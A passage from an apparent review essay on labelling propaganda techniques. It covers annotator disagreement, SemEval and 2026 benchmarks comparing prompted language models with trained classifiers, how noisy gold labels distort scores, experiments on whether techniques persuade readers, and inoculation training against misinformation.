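A larger and better-documented experiment tested a related task, deciding what position a party takes in a sentence. In *Whose truth is it anyway?*, van der Velden, Loecherbach and colleagues (2025) recruited about 2,000 people in the Netherlands and 2,000 in the United States. Some participants read explicit statements, such as "Republicans say immigration should be made more difficult". Others read vague ones, such as "Republicans say many immigrants are crossing our borders", which strictly speaking takes no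 position. Some participants saw "X" in place of the party's name.

Participants mostly gave the expected answer on explicit sentences, and how far their own views were from the party's made practically no difference. On vague sentences, ideological distance shifted the answers by about ten percentage points in the Netherlands and five in the United States, but in opposite directions and under different definitions of a correct answer. People with more political knowledge were more often right in the Netherlands and less often right in the United States. Van der Velden and colleagues conclude that ideology and knowledge can interfere with annotation, but the effects they found were small and mixed.

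The party's name had a clearer effect. About 85% of participants read a position into a vague sentence when they saw the name, compared with 80% when they saw "X". An Austrian study by Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer (2018), which van der Velden and colleagues cite, found that coders who read the same sentence were more likely to judge a left-wing party favourable to immigration and a populist right-wing party opposed to it.

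Identifying a party's position is a different task from identifying a propaganda technique, and the participants were members of online panels with no training as annotators. But annotators have to make a similar inference when they label an appeal to fear that only implies the idea it supports, as the 2023 guidelines allow. "Many immigrants are crossing our borders" may look like an appeal to fear when the speaker is a known opponent of immigration, and like plain reporting otherwise. This suggests that knowing the speaker could affect labels for implicit appeals to fear more than annotators' own politics do, though the experiment didn't test this.

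There is less evidence about nationality. The two countries in van der Velden and colleagues' experiment differed in their parties and test sentences as well as their people, so the effect of nationality can't be isolated. Helwe and colleagues suggest that their varied backgrounds limited their bias. The five annotators were three French researchers, one Lebanese and one German, all computer scientists and none a native English speaker. They settled the labels together, so their individual readings can't be compared by nationality. The Italian dataset records each annotator's labels separately, but its two annotators were colleagues from the same country, and a difference between two people can't show how larger groups differ.

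*Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* reports that people react differently to political images, and that the aspect of identity that best explains those differences varies from image to image. If this is also true of technique labels, a team with equal numbers of left-wing and right-wing annotators could still miss some of the differences that matter. But the paper measured whether people reacted positively or negatively, which is less similar to labelling techniques than judging a party's position is.

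### What each side has to explain

Those who think that several labels can be right have to explain why training and discussion raise agreement. Discussion removes slips, which Plank's view allows for, but the labels that the Italian annotators chose separately also became more alike from round to round. They may have been learning a convention, such as calling every rhetorical question "doubt", just as drivers in one country all keep to the left although it isn't the correct side. If so, two teams trained separately would each agree among themselves but differ from each other. If they were learning to apply the definitions correctly, the teams should converge. The 2019 corpus can't be used to test this, because its two teams worked on separate articles. Convention is a less natural explanation for the meme project, where the expert's feedback quickly cleared up misunderstood definitions.

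Anyone who thinks that rules determine the right label has to explain why trained annotators still disagree. The Italian annotators had discussed more than a thousand tweets and helped revise the guidelines, so inexperience probably doesn't explain their remaining disagreements. But lasting disagreement doesn't prove that there is no single right answer. Basile and colleagues cite a study in which pathologists grading ovarian cancer slides reached a kappa of only 0.25, and few people would conclude that a tumour has several correct grades.

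But a doctor can check a grade against the course of the disease, whereas an annotator has only the definition and the text. When these allow two labels, as with "a man like that" in the leaflet, neither annotator has missed anything that would settle the question. It therefore seems reasonable to accept both labels in such cases, and to require a single label where the definition allows only one.

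How often the definitions allow more than one correct label depends partly on which labels are in the list. The nearest thing to an estimate is the 28% of passages with alternatives in Helwe and colleagues' test set, but some of those alternatives exist because the list includes closely related labels. For example, abusive ad hominem was also a correct label for 38% of the guilt by association passages, and Helwe and colleagues regard both as types of ad hominem. A list with a single label for personal attacks would have had fewer passages with two correct labels.

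## 2020-2026: automated labelling

### Classifiers trained on people's labels

In the 2019 competition, software had to find each passage and name its technique in one step, and the best team's F1 was only 0.25. *SemEval-2020 Task 11* therefore split the job into two tasks so that teams could concentrate on one. The first was to mark every passage that contained any of the 14 techniques, without saying which, and the second was to name the techniques in passages that were already marked.

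Of the 250 teams that signed up, 44 submitted results. Team Hitachi won the finding task with an F1 of 0.52, and team ApplicaAI won the naming task with 0.64, after the organisers fixed a bug in their scoring software. Marking random spans scored 0.003 on the finding task, and a program that looked only at a passage's length named about a quarter of the techniques correctly. Both winners built on models from the BERT family. Hitachi combined several of them, and ApplicaAI used its own system to label extra text, then retrained on the human and machine labels together.

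If a system labelled the passages it found as accurately as ApplicaAI labelled passages marked by people, its combined score would be about 0.52 × 0.64 = 0.33. That is higher than the 2019 score of 0.25, but it covers 14 techniques instead of 18.

For the 2023 competition, Piskorski and colleagues dropped span boundaries and asked teams to identify which of 23 techniques appeared in each paragraph. Teams had training articles in six languages, and at the testing stage the organisers added three more languages without training data.

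| Language | Training articles | Winning F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Italian | 227 | 0.55 |
| German | 132 | 0.51 |
| French | 158 | 0.47 |
| Polish | 145 | 0.43 |
| Russian | 143 | 0.39 |
| English | 446 | 0.38 |
| Georgian | None | 0.46 |
| Spanish | None | 0.38 |
| Greek | None | 0.27 |

These scores are micro-averaged, which means they pool all the labels, so common techniques such as loaded language count most. A macro-averaged score gives each technique equal weight. The winning English system had a micro F1 of 0.38 and a macro F1 of 0.13, so it must have done very badly on most of the 23 techniques.

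The team KInITVeraAI came first in six of the nine languages with a single multilingual model trained on all the available articles. The model's scores averaged 0.45 on the six training languages and 0.37 on the other three, so much of what it learned carried over to languages with no labelled training data. The Georgian result looks surprisingly good, but it comes from only 29 articles.

### Four tests of language models

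A large language model can label text from written instructions (a prompt) without labelled examples. Four papers from 2026 tested this on different material. The table gives the best F1 from prompting alone and from a model that the same researchers trained on labelled data for the same task.

| Test | Newest models prompted | Task | Best prompted | Best trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piskorski and colleagues | GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemma 3 | Six broad groups, by sentence | 0.40 Bulgarian, 0.36 Polish, 0.28 Russian | None on this task |
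| Creanga and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 | 14 techniques, by article | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Afroz and colleagues | Mistral Small 3.2, Qwen3-32B, GPT-4o mini | 20 techniques, by span | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Kmainasi and colleagues | GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 techniques, by sentence | 0.28 English, 0.36 Arabic | 0.39 English, 0.58 Arabic |

The rows can't be ranked against each other, because deciding whether an article contains loaded language is much easier than finding the loaded words.

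Piskorski and colleagues tested five language models on sentences from their Bulgarian, Polish and Russian corpus. The models did best on attacks on reputation and manipulative wording, with F1 scores mostly between 0.40 and 0.50, and worst on distraction and calls, where no score exceeded 0.28. They also trained a small model for each language on all 25 techniques. The Bulgarian model had a macro F1 of 0.24 and the Polish model 0.23, close to the 0.24 to 0.29 that the language models reached when choosing among only six groups. The Russian model, which had about a third as much training data, scored 0.07.

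Creanga, Lihor and Dinu (2026), in *Unmasking Propaganda*, gave 17 models whole articles from the 2020 corpus and asked which of the 14 techniques were present. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, with an F1 of 0.636. It found 78% of the techniques that annotators had marked, but only 54% of the techniques it named were ones they had marked. A much smaller model, DeBERTa V3 Large, reached 0.632 after training on labelled articles.

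Creanga and colleagues claim a new record on the 2020 naming task, but the 2020 teams had to name the technique in each passage. The corrected winning score from 2020, 0.637, is also slightly higher than their 0.636. They call their score a macro average, but Gemini's scores on the 14 techniques average only about 0.52. The 0.636 must therefore be a pooled score, raised by Gemini's 0.94 on loaded language, which appears in nearly every article.

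Afroz and colleagues used the Indian news articles about the citizenship law and the farmers' protests to develop ReCoT, a method for improving prompts. A language model first reads each training article, writes out its reasoning and marks spans. In each of 25 rounds, it tries again with its reasoning about a few other articles as examples. ReCoT keeps the new reasoning only if the resulting spans match the gold labels better than before. A few of the pieces of reasoning kept then go into the prompt for new articles. This raised Mistral Small's F1 from 0.26 to 0.36. Training the same model directly on the labels gave 0.41.

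The ranking of the two methods depends on how they are scored, so neither result alone shows whether training is worthwhile. The 0.36 and 0.41 come from a measure that gives credit for words shared by two spans. Under the 2019 formula for partial overlaps, which compares positions in the text, ReCoT scored 0.28 and the trained model 0.21.

Kmainasi and colleagues tested the newest models, GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, by giving them definitions of the 23 techniques. Gemini had the best prompted score on English sentences, 0.28, but a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, reached 0.39 after training on English sentences. On the harder task of finding spans in English, GPT-5 scored 0.20, Gemini 0.22 and the best trained model 0.26.

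All these models are from earlier generations, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which OpenAI and Google have since replaced. Newer models have usually done better so far. In the test on whole articles, Gemini 1.0 Pro scored 0.37 and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.64. On Arabic spans, GPT-4 scored 0.12 in a 2024 study, and GPT-5 scored 0.22 on the same sentences with a different prompt. Current models would probably beat the figures in the table, but they may still fall well short of 1, more because of the labels than the models.

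### Merging techniques into broad groups

Kmainasi and colleagues scored the same systems on the same sentences in two ways, first on choosing between the individual techniques in the 2023 list and then on choosing between its six groups. Scores were about ten points higher for the groups.

| System | English, 23 techniques | English, 6 groups | Arabic, 23 techniques | Arabic, 6 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
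| Same label for every sentence | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5 | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, trained | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.68 |

The "same label" row shows how much of the gain comes from merging making the task easier. In English, always giving the most common answer gains only three or four points from merging, so most of GPT-5's improvement seems real. It presumably comes from sentences where GPT-5 picked a neighbouring technique, such as doubt instead of questioning the reputation, which counts as correct after merging. In Arabic, always giving the most common answer gains nine points and GPT-5 gains eleven, so the improvement shows very little about GPT-5's ability there.

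A group name is also less useful to a reader. "Justification" covers appeals to fear, authority and popularity, and a teacher would want to ask different questions about each. The models weren't reliable even at the group level. On the Slavic texts, their scores for justification ranged from 0 to 0.38, and in Bulgarian none exceeded 0.22.

### Definitions and examples in the prompt

To test cleanly whether guidelines help, researchers would need to run one model on the same passages with and without them. Kmainasi and colleagues always included definitions, and the prompts that Creanga and colleagues print have none. Comparing their results can't replace that test, because one group labelled sentences and the other whole articles. Definitions alone don't ensure accurate labelling, since GPT-5 had all 23 and still scored 0.28 on English sentences.

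Kmainasi and colleagues gave Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, up to five labelled examples in the prompt for each sentence. Five random examples raised its score on the 23 techniques only from 0.24 to 0.27 in Arabic. In English, the score was 0.13 and rose by less than 0.01. Five examples similar in meaning to the sentence raised the score to 0.38 in Arabic and 0.17 in English. However, the similar examples lowered the model's score for detecting whether an English sentence contained any technique at all, from 0.68 to 0.63.

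The experiment can't separate two ways that similar examples may help. They may show the model what a technique looks like, and they may show it how these particular annotators labelled nearly identical sentences. The second effect would raise the score without making the model better at recognising techniques elsewhere.

Afroz and colleagues found that examples can also lower scores. On the Indian articles, Mistral Small scored 0.26 with no example, 0.32 with one and 0.15 with two, while GPT-4o mini scored 0.29, 0.25 and 0.28. The refined reasoning that helped on Indian news did not clearly help on the 2020 corpus, where its best score of 0.20 was no better than Mistral's with one ordinary example.

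They suggest that the Indian articles all concern two events, so any example is on topic, whereas the 2020 corpus covers many unrelated subjects. One of their own results doesn't fit this explanation. When they used reasoning about Indian news as examples for the 2020 corpus, Mistral scored between 0.19 and 0.22, slightly better than the 0.16 to 0.17 it reached with reasoning about the 2020 corpus itself. If the topic mattered most, examples about Indian farmers should have led to lower scores on articles from American news sites.

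### Repeated runs and reworded instructions

A language model chooses each next word from a range of likely ones, so it can give different answers to the same prompt. Setting the model's "temperature" to zero reduces this variation by making it pick the likeliest word every time. Piskorski and colleagues did this to make their results as repeatable as possible, and Kmainasi and colleagues also used zero. Afroz and colleagues used a temperature of 1, which leaves the variation in. All three groups scored the models only against gold labels, so they did not measure how often a model repeats its own label.

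Creanga and colleagues ran each model with two prompts that differed mainly in whether they asked the model to explain why each technique was present. Dividing recall by precision gives the number of labels a model produced for each gold label. For GPT-4.1, this was about 1.3 (0.71 / 0.54) with the plain prompt and about 2.6 (0.95 / 0.37) with the prompt that asked for explanations. So at least about half of the labels in its second set of answers were missing from the first, although the articles and the list of techniques were the same.

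Asking for an explanation affected GPT-4.1 the most. It had little effect on Gemini 2.5 Flash, which went from 1.4 to 1.6 labels per gold label and whose F1 fell by two points. Some of any difference may be random variation, since the paper reports one score for each model and prompt.

Asking a model to reason before it answers (chain of thought) had no consistent effect in the newest models either. On the 23 techniques in Arabic, it raised GPT-5's score from 0.31 to 0.36 and lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 0.30 to 0.22. In English, it made little difference to either model.

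A model's score can depend on whether a prompt asks for one answer or several. Kmainasi and colleagues gave the small Qwen model one task per prompt, but asked GPT-5 and Gemini for all the answers at once. To check the effect, they also ran Qwen with the combined prompt. Its Arabic score fell from 0.24 to 0.10 on the 23 techniques, but rose from 0.44 to 0.52 on whether a sentence contained any technique. That second score reached 0.64, practically level with GPT-5, when Qwen also reasoned before answering. Comparing Qwen and GPT-5 with different prompts would therefore have measured the effect of the prompts as well as the difference between the models.

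A researcher who uses a language model to count techniques should settle on one prompt before starting, and report how much the counts change under another reasonable wording. If two newspapers are labelled with different versions of a prompt, one could appear to use twice as much propaganda as the other when both use the same amount.

A model can give the same labels every time and still be wrong. Two runs of one model share the same biases, so their agreement adds almost no evidence that a label is correct. Agreement between two people is better evidence because they judged the text separately, though they may share a prejudice. A majority vote over several runs reduces random errors but not systematic ones.

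### Models compared with people

The most direct comparison between annotators and models comes from the Indian articles. Pairs of annotators agreed with an F1 of 0.63, while the best prompted model scored 0.36 against the gold labels and the best trained model scored 0.41. Afroz and colleagues scored the annotators by a stricter rule that counts only unbroken stretches of shared text, which should have favoured the models. The human figure rests on only 46 spans, but the gap of more than 20 points still suggests that these models agreed with people less than the annotators agreed with each other.

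The comparison between systems and annotators gives a different result when the annotators are less evenly matched. In the 2023 project, the better half of the annotators had an average F1 of 0.60 against the final labels, and the weaker half had 0.28. The winning systems scored between these averages, from 0.38 to 0.55 on the six training languages. The comparison is rough, because the annotators had helped to settle the final labels and because they marked spans while the systems labelled paragraphs. It does suggest that a trained system can be as close to the final labels as a below-average annotator.

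Untrained people may do no better than a language model. The four volunteers who labelled 20 texts for Helwe and colleagues' fallacy project scored 0.19 for finding and naming fallacies, and GPT-5 scored about the same on English news spans. The lists, texts and scoring rules all differed, so the comparison is only suggestive. A claim that a model labels "as well as people" clearly means very different things depending on whether the people are volunteers, hired annotators or the researchers who wrote the definitions.

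Kmainasi and colleagues report gamma for their annotators and F1 for their models, so their published figures cannot be used to compare the two. The simplest remedy would be to score each annotator with the same F1 formula as the models, against labels that the annotator did not help decide.

### Fear, authority and doubt

Few of the tests report separate scores for these three labels. The table collects those that do.

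| System | Task | Fear | Authority | Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ApplicaAI, 2020 | Name the technique in a marked passage | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | List the techniques in an article | 0.64 | 0.33 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | List the techniques in an article | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Small model, trained on Bulgarian | Label sentences, 25 techniques | 0.40 | 0 | 0.53 |
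| Small model, trained on Polish | Label sentences, 25 techniques | 0.41 | 0.61 | 0.22 |
| Small model, trained on Russian | Label sentences, 25 techniques | 0 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, trained, on English | Label sentences, 23 techniques | 0.12 | – | 0.14 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, trained, on Arabic | Label sentences, 23 techniques | 0.08 | – | 0.08 |

None of the three is reliably easy or hard. *SemEval-2020 Task 11* describes doubt as the hardest technique to recognise, but the winner scored 0.56 on it, higher than on most of the other techniques.

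Many of the entries are based on only a few cases. The Polish score of 0.61 for authority comes from 12 test sentences and the Bulgarian score of 0 from six, so different results on a few sentences would change both scores greatly. The small models also had very unequal numbers of training examples, with 71 sentences for authority in Polish, 35 in Bulgarian and 12 in Russian.

Among the prompted models, Gemini 2.5 Flash did about twice as well on fear as on authority, and none of the 11 models that Creanga and colleagues score separately exceeded 0.43 on authority. One likely reason is that the 2020 annotators marked an authority only when it was the sole support for a claim. The prompt didn't include that rule, so a model that knew only the name of the technique might have counted every quoted expert. Frightening language is easier to recognise from the name alone.

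The low English and Arabic scores are harder to attribute to a lack of training data, because the trained Qwen model had more than 18,000 training sentences in each language. It scored 0.44 on loaded language in English and 0.80 in Arabic, but close to zero on rare techniques. It scored exactly zero on 11 of the 14 Arabic techniques with fewer than 20 test cases. A tool with these scores could be useful for finding emotional words, but a newspaper reader relying on it to spot appeals to fear would miss nearly all of them or see many false alarms.

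### What noisy gold labels hide

All these scores are calculated as if the gold labels were correct, although trained annotators disagreed about many of the passages before somebody chose the final labels. Suppose two equally competent teams, A and B, label the same 100 sentences. Each marks 20 as appeals to fear, but only 12 sentences are in both sets. If team A's labels are the gold labels, four imaginary systems would score as follows.

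| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels exactly as team B does | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Finds 12 of team A's sentences and marks 8 that neither team would accept | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Marks only the 12 sentences that both teams accept | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Copies every choice of team A | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Only the second system makes real mistakes, but it gets the same score as the first, which works as well as a trained team. The fourth gets a perfect score partly because it reproduces eight choices that a second competent team would reject. Readers therefore can't distinguish a defensible reading from a mistake, or good judgement from imitation, by the score alone.

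Real corpora probably contain both effects. In one of the errors that Afroz and colleagues list, their model clearly failed, missing the obvious ridicule in the remark that a promise of citizenship was "just a lollipop and a show-off". In another, annotators had marked a long clause accusing an organisation of targeting a community through a policy in two named districts, and the model marked only "targeting a particular community". Afroz and colleagues count this as an error of omission, but the model's version is arguably better under the 2019 and 2023 instructions to mark as little text as possible.

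Training lets a system learn annotators' habits in a way that prompting doesn't. The Arabic results illustrate this best. About half of the Arabic test sentences are labelled loaded language, so a program that gave every sentence this label would score 0.47, while GPT-5 scored 0.36 even when it reasoned first. A trained model soon learns how freely these annotators used the label, but GPT-5 had the definition without that information. Some of the trained models' lead over GPT-5 in Arabic must therefore come from learning the annotators' habits, though the scores don't show how much.

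Labelling habits also differ between collections that share a list of techniques. Kmainasi and colleagues trained a model on an older, much smaller collection to decide whether an English sentence contained any technique. It scored 0.64 on test sentences from that collection and 0.58 on those from their new one. When they trained it on the new collection, it scored 0.71 on the new test sentences, but its score on the old ones fell to 0.59. They attribute the fall to overfitting, which means learning details of the training data that don't hold elsewhere. The same pattern would have appeared if annotators had become stricter or more generous between the two collections.

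Something similar may explain why English had the lowest winning score of the six training languages in 2023, despite having the most training articles. Those articles came from the 2020 corpus, with slightly adapted labels, and averaged 16 marked techniques each. The English test articles were new and averaged 33, although they were shorter. The organisers therefore scored the systems on labels twice as dense as those in the training data. Italian and Polish test articles also had more marked techniques than the training articles, but the increase was largest in English.

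In the 2020 competition, the organisers had at least three experts who had not taken part in the original annotation recheck the labels on the test articles, but not on the articles that teams used to tune their systems. In the finding task, the team that ranked first on the tuning articles came 25th on the test articles, and the team that ranked second came 18th. The organisers suspect overfitting. They may be right, but the extra check is another possible cause, since those teams had tuned their systems to labels that no outside expert had revised.

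Piskorski and colleagues acknowledge that some of the annotators' subjectivity will remain in the data and "will eventually be learned by models trained on it".

Small differences between systems therefore mean little. The top three teams in the 2020 naming task scored 0.637, 0.633 and 0.631, and a different pair of annotators could easily have reversed their order. The highest score worth aiming for is also unknown. Researchers could estimate it by having a second team label the test articles from scratch and scoring its labels as if they were a system's. If the second team reached 0.60, a system at 0.58 would be about as good as the measure can detect, and one at 0.90 would be suspicious.

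### Explanations written to fit the label

Some researchers hope that explanations will make labels easier to trust, because a reader can check the reasons for a label even without knowing how the technique is defined. But people may find an explanation convincing even when the label is wrong.

Kmainasi and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1 model each sentence with its gold label, techniques and marked spans, and had it write an explanation. The model did not have to choose the label itself. In the earlier study whose procedure they followed, three people rated such explanations for faithfulness, clarity, plausibility and informativeness, and agreed closely (0.89 to 0.95, where 1 is the maximum). But a good language model can write a clear and plausible paragraph explaining why "Can we really trust a man like that?" is doubt, or why it is questioning the reputation. High ratings for both would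 show that the model writes well, but not which label is correct.

The model wrote the refined explanations for Indian news without seeing the gold labels, but Afroz and colleagues kept a new version only when its spans matched those labels better. They asked 11 ordinary readers and nine experts to rate 20 explanations from the start of the process and 20 from the end, without saying which were which. The share that readers rated "good" for clarity rose from 15% to 67%, and for relevance to the text from 21% to 85%. The experts also judged whether each explanation kept to its intended technique, and rated none of the early explanations "good" on this, compared with 83% of the later ones.

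The improvement in clarity is probably real, since the raters did not know the origin of each text. The experts' verdict on technique is weaker evidence. They had annotated the dataset themselves, and the researchers had selected explanations that agreed with those annotations, so the experts' approval was to be expected.

Good automatic scores are even easier to get for explanations. Kmainasi and colleagues measured how close in meaning each generated explanation was to o1's, on a scale where identical texts score 1. Their trained model scored 0.72 in English. Randomly paired o1 explanations, which explained different sentences, scored 0.63.

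A better test would show people explanations for both right and wrong labels, without showing them the gold labels. If raters could tell the two kinds of explanation apart, that would be some evidence that an explanation helps readers check its label, whereas equal marks would mean that raters were responding to the writing.

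## 2022-2026: do the techniques persuade, and does learning them help

Even reliable labels would be of little use if the techniques did not affect readers, or if they were as common in honest journalism as in propaganda. Since 2022, researchers have tested both possibilities and returned to Miller's question of whether people who can recognise the techniques are harder to mislead.

### Seven techniques in messages about the climate

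*Understanding the impact of persuasion techniques in climate change mis- and disinformation* (Bruns, Gaudeul and Nohlen, 2026) reports an experiment with 5,121 people in Germany, France, Ireland, Italy and Poland. Each participant read eight short statements about climate change, four true and four false (for example, that global warming is good for most people on Earth). Three were plain, and the other five each used a different persuasion technique, picked at random from seven. The same claim could appear on its own or after words such as "Renowned climate scientists are confident in their assessment that". Participants then rated their agreement with each claim from 1 to 6.

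Whether a claim was true affected agreement far more than whether it used a technique. Agreement averaged 4.5 for true claims and 3.3 for false ones, while using a technique lowered agreement by about 0.1 (d = −0.06). The drop was 0.15 for true claims and 0.04 for false ones, though the second could be due to chance. The table shows how much each technique changed agreement compared with a plain statement. Each figure for false claims is the sum of two published estimates.

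| Technique | True claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal to authority | −0.07 | +0.17 |
| Black-and-white fallacy | −0.11 | +0.09 |
| Bandwagon | −0.07 | +0.01 |
| Doubt | −0.11 | −0.05 |
| Loaded language | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Thought-terminating cliché | −0.25 | −0.19 |
| Name calling | −0.35 | −0.17 |

Only the appeal to authority and the black-and-white fallacy made people agree more with false claims. The larger effect was 0.17 points, or about 0.11 standard deviations. Tannenbaum and colleagues found an average effect of 0.29 standard deviations for frightening messages, most of them about health.

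People who believed the false claims more when scientists seemed to endorse them may have been reasoning sensibly. Most Europeans already know that climate scientists think humans are warming the planet, so they learn nothing new from hearing it again. Hearing that renowned scientists believe the opposite would be news if it were true, and a listener applying the formula for expert testimony should then give the claim more weight. These participants were misled by a lie about what experts think, which they could not check during the experiment.

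Doubt had little effect on agreement. It lowered agreement with true claims by 0.11 and with false ones by 0.05, and the difference between the two could be due to chance. Participants also rated how convincing each statement was. Doubt lowered this rating by 0.30 for true statements and barely changed it for false ones.

These figures depend on which sentences the researchers chose to represent each technique. Their doubt versions included the remark that people who don't recognise the claim "evidently lack elementary knowledge and expertise". Their name calling versions described opponents as biased "so-called" experts or as paid lobbyists who do not care about the truth. Many annotators would label the lobbyist sentence as doubt or questioning the reputation. If the researchers had classified it that way, doubt would probably have seemed much more off-putting and name calling less so.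 Bruns and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check whether participants or independent raters saw the techniques as distinct.

Adding a technique also lengthened the statements from an average of 42 words to 65, and participants found them harder to understand. The overall effect remained when the researchers adjusted for difficulty. The seven techniques did not include appeal to fear, so the evidence on fear still comes mostly from health messages.

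One of the study's more surprising findings may be an artefact of how it measured reactions. Bruns and colleagues report that people with strong views on climate change, for or against, reacted more to techniques than moderates did. They measured a person's reaction as the gap between average agreement with the five statements that used techniques and with the three plain ones. Both sets had an odd number of statements, so neither could be split evenly between true and false claims. A firm believer in climate change might rate every true claim 6 and every false claim 1, whatever the wording. If three of the five technique statements and one of the three plain ones are true, this person averages 4.0 on the first set and 2.7 on the second, and so seems to react strongly to techniques. Someone who rates everything 3 has the same average on both sets and so seems unaffected by techniques.

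*Testing the impact of fallacies and contrarian claims in climate change misinformation* describes a related experiment with 1,311 Americans, using 30 fake Facebook posts that combined different kinds of climate denial with different kinds of fallacy. The kind of denial substantially affected how credible the posts seemed, and attacks on climate solutions seemed the most credible. The kind of fallacy had no effect. Together, the two experiments suggest that what a message claims matters more than which technique it uses, at least when people read one short text about a familiar subject. Neither experiment tested the effect of repetition, though real campaigns repeat their messages for months.

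The Joint Research Centre's *Understanding the Impact of Persuasion Techniques in Misinformation*, a briefing on the European experiment, advises caution in using persuasion techniques even to promote facts. That advice is sensible for insults and clichés but less convincing for appeals to authority, whose small negative effect on true claims could be due to chance.

### Techniques in propaganda and in ordinary news

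Jose and colleagues trained software on the 2019 corpus and used it to count six techniques in human-written news articles. All six were more common in propaganda than in other articles. The paper reports test statistics rather than rates. If it compared 100 articles of each kind, as the numbers suggest, these statistics imply that a random propaganda article would have more name calling than a random ordinary one about 88% of the time, counting ties as half. The figure would be 78% for flag-waving and for doubt, and 68% for appeals to fear, where 50% would mean no difference. An appeal to fear is therefore weak evidence that an article is propaganda, and the figure for doubt comes from a detector that the researchers considered too unreliable to use elsewhere.

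The comparison is also partly circular. Jose and colleagues decided which articles were propaganda using a second program, trained partly on the same 2019 corpus as the first. If both programs learned that angry adjectives are typical of propaganda, the first would find more of them in the articles the second selected.

Ordinary news contains plenty of propaganda techniques too. Jose and colleagues counted only 13 of the 370 articles they took from the 2019 corpus as non-propaganda, although more than one in six articles in the full corpus came from outlets not rated as propagandistic. They seem to have counted an article as propaganda if annotators had marked any technique in it. If so, most of the articles from those outlets probably contained at least one. Bruns and colleagues used software to search 7,240 paragraphs about climate change from September 2023, and it found all seven of their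 techniques in both mainstream outlets and outlets known for misinformation. They treat the frequencies as rough because they had not tested the software on these texts.

Some of the difference between outlets may come from the kinds of article they print. *Propaganda Forensics* (Icard, Vuichard and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Géraud Faye and colleagues in which 78% of articles from a propaganda campaign were opinion and 3% were reporting, compared with 55% and 38% in the mainstream press. Columnists are supposed to argue, and they use loaded language and doubt more freely than reporters do. A high count of techniques may therefore show only that an outlet prints a lot of opinion. A fair test would compare propagandistic opinion pieces with mainstream ones.

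Missing sources may be a better sign of propaganda. An earlier study by Faye's group, which Icard and colleagues also cite, found adequate sources in 35% of propagandist articles and 80% of mainstream ones. Technique labels mark only what a text contains, so they don't capture missing sources, just as the 2019 list didn't capture one-sided selection because it left out card stacking.

Technique labels may still help software that also uses other evidence. Icard and colleagues cite work by Nikolaos Nikolaidis and colleagues (2024), in which features based on techniques helped to distinguish propaganda, highly partisan news and conspiracy theories. But these categories differ in style and purpose, and a technique label doesn't show whether a claim is false. Bruns and colleagues wrote true statements using every technique on their list.

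### Ninety-second lessons

"Inoculation" training, named by analogy with vaccines, warns people that someone may try to mislead them, shows them a weakened example and explains the trick. Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022), in *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, made five inoculation videos, each about 90 seconds long. They used harmless examples, including one from the cartoon *Family Guy*, so that viewers would not feel the lesson was aimed at their politics.

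In six experiments with 6,464 Americans, participants watched either one of these videos or an unrelated one. They then rated ten invented social media posts, some using the technique and some neutral. The table shows how much better the trained group distinguished the two kinds of post in the first five experiments, in standard deviations (d). The differences marked with an asterisk could be due to chance.

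| Video | Recognising the technique | Judging trustworthiness | Choosing what to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional language | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Incoherent arguments | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.10* |
| False dichotomies | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Scapegoating | 0.28 | 0.10* | 0.11* |
| Personal attacks | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

The sixth experiment tested the emotional language video again a year later and found somewhat larger effects. In every experiment, however, people's recognition of the technique improved more than their judgement of what to trust or share (see table). Miller assumed that recognising a technique would protect people from it, but the smaller gains in judgement suggest that it does so only partly.

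The researchers then ran two of the videos as advertisements on YouTube. Within a day, some viewers saw a headline, such as one that offered a choice between better schools and less street crime, and chose the technique it used from four options. Of the 22,632 people who answered, about half had not seen a video. Those who had seen one did better, but the difference (h = 0.09, a measure for comparing proportions) amounts to at most 4.5 percentage points. It fell just short of 0.10, the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance to count as meaningful. A small gain can still be worthwhile when an advertisement reaches a million people cheaply, but the YouTube test measured only whether people could recognize a technique.

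### Better judgement or more suspicion

Someone who calls every headline false will catch all the false ones but also reject every true one. Researchers therefore need to separate discrimination, the ability to tell true from false, from response bias, the tendency to favour one answer. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, compares this to a radar operator deciding whether a blip is a plane or static. An operator who reports every blip misses no planes but raises many false alarms.

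*Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) reanalysed five earlier studies of two online games, *Bad News* and *Go Viral!*. *Bad News* teaches techniques by having players spread misinformation. When the true and false items were comparable, neither game made players better at telling them apart. Instead, players became more likely to call any news false. This resembles Max Lerner's wartime charge that lessons in propaganda bred "universal skepticism".

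The earlier studies had mostly compared average ratings. Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke, in *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment*, argue that subtracting the average rating of false items from that of true ones doesn't solve the problem. To see why, suppose that training only makes people more suspicious.

| | True stories believed | False stories believed | Difference |
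|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 95% | 60% | 35 points |
| After training | 80% | 29% | 51 points |

The difference has grown by 16 points, which looks like better judgement. The standard model of such decisions, signal detection theory, assumes that true and false stories produce two overlapping bell curves of apparent truth, and that a person believes any story above some cut-off. Discrimination is the distance between the centres of the curves:

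d′ = z(share of true stories believed) − z(share of false stories believed)

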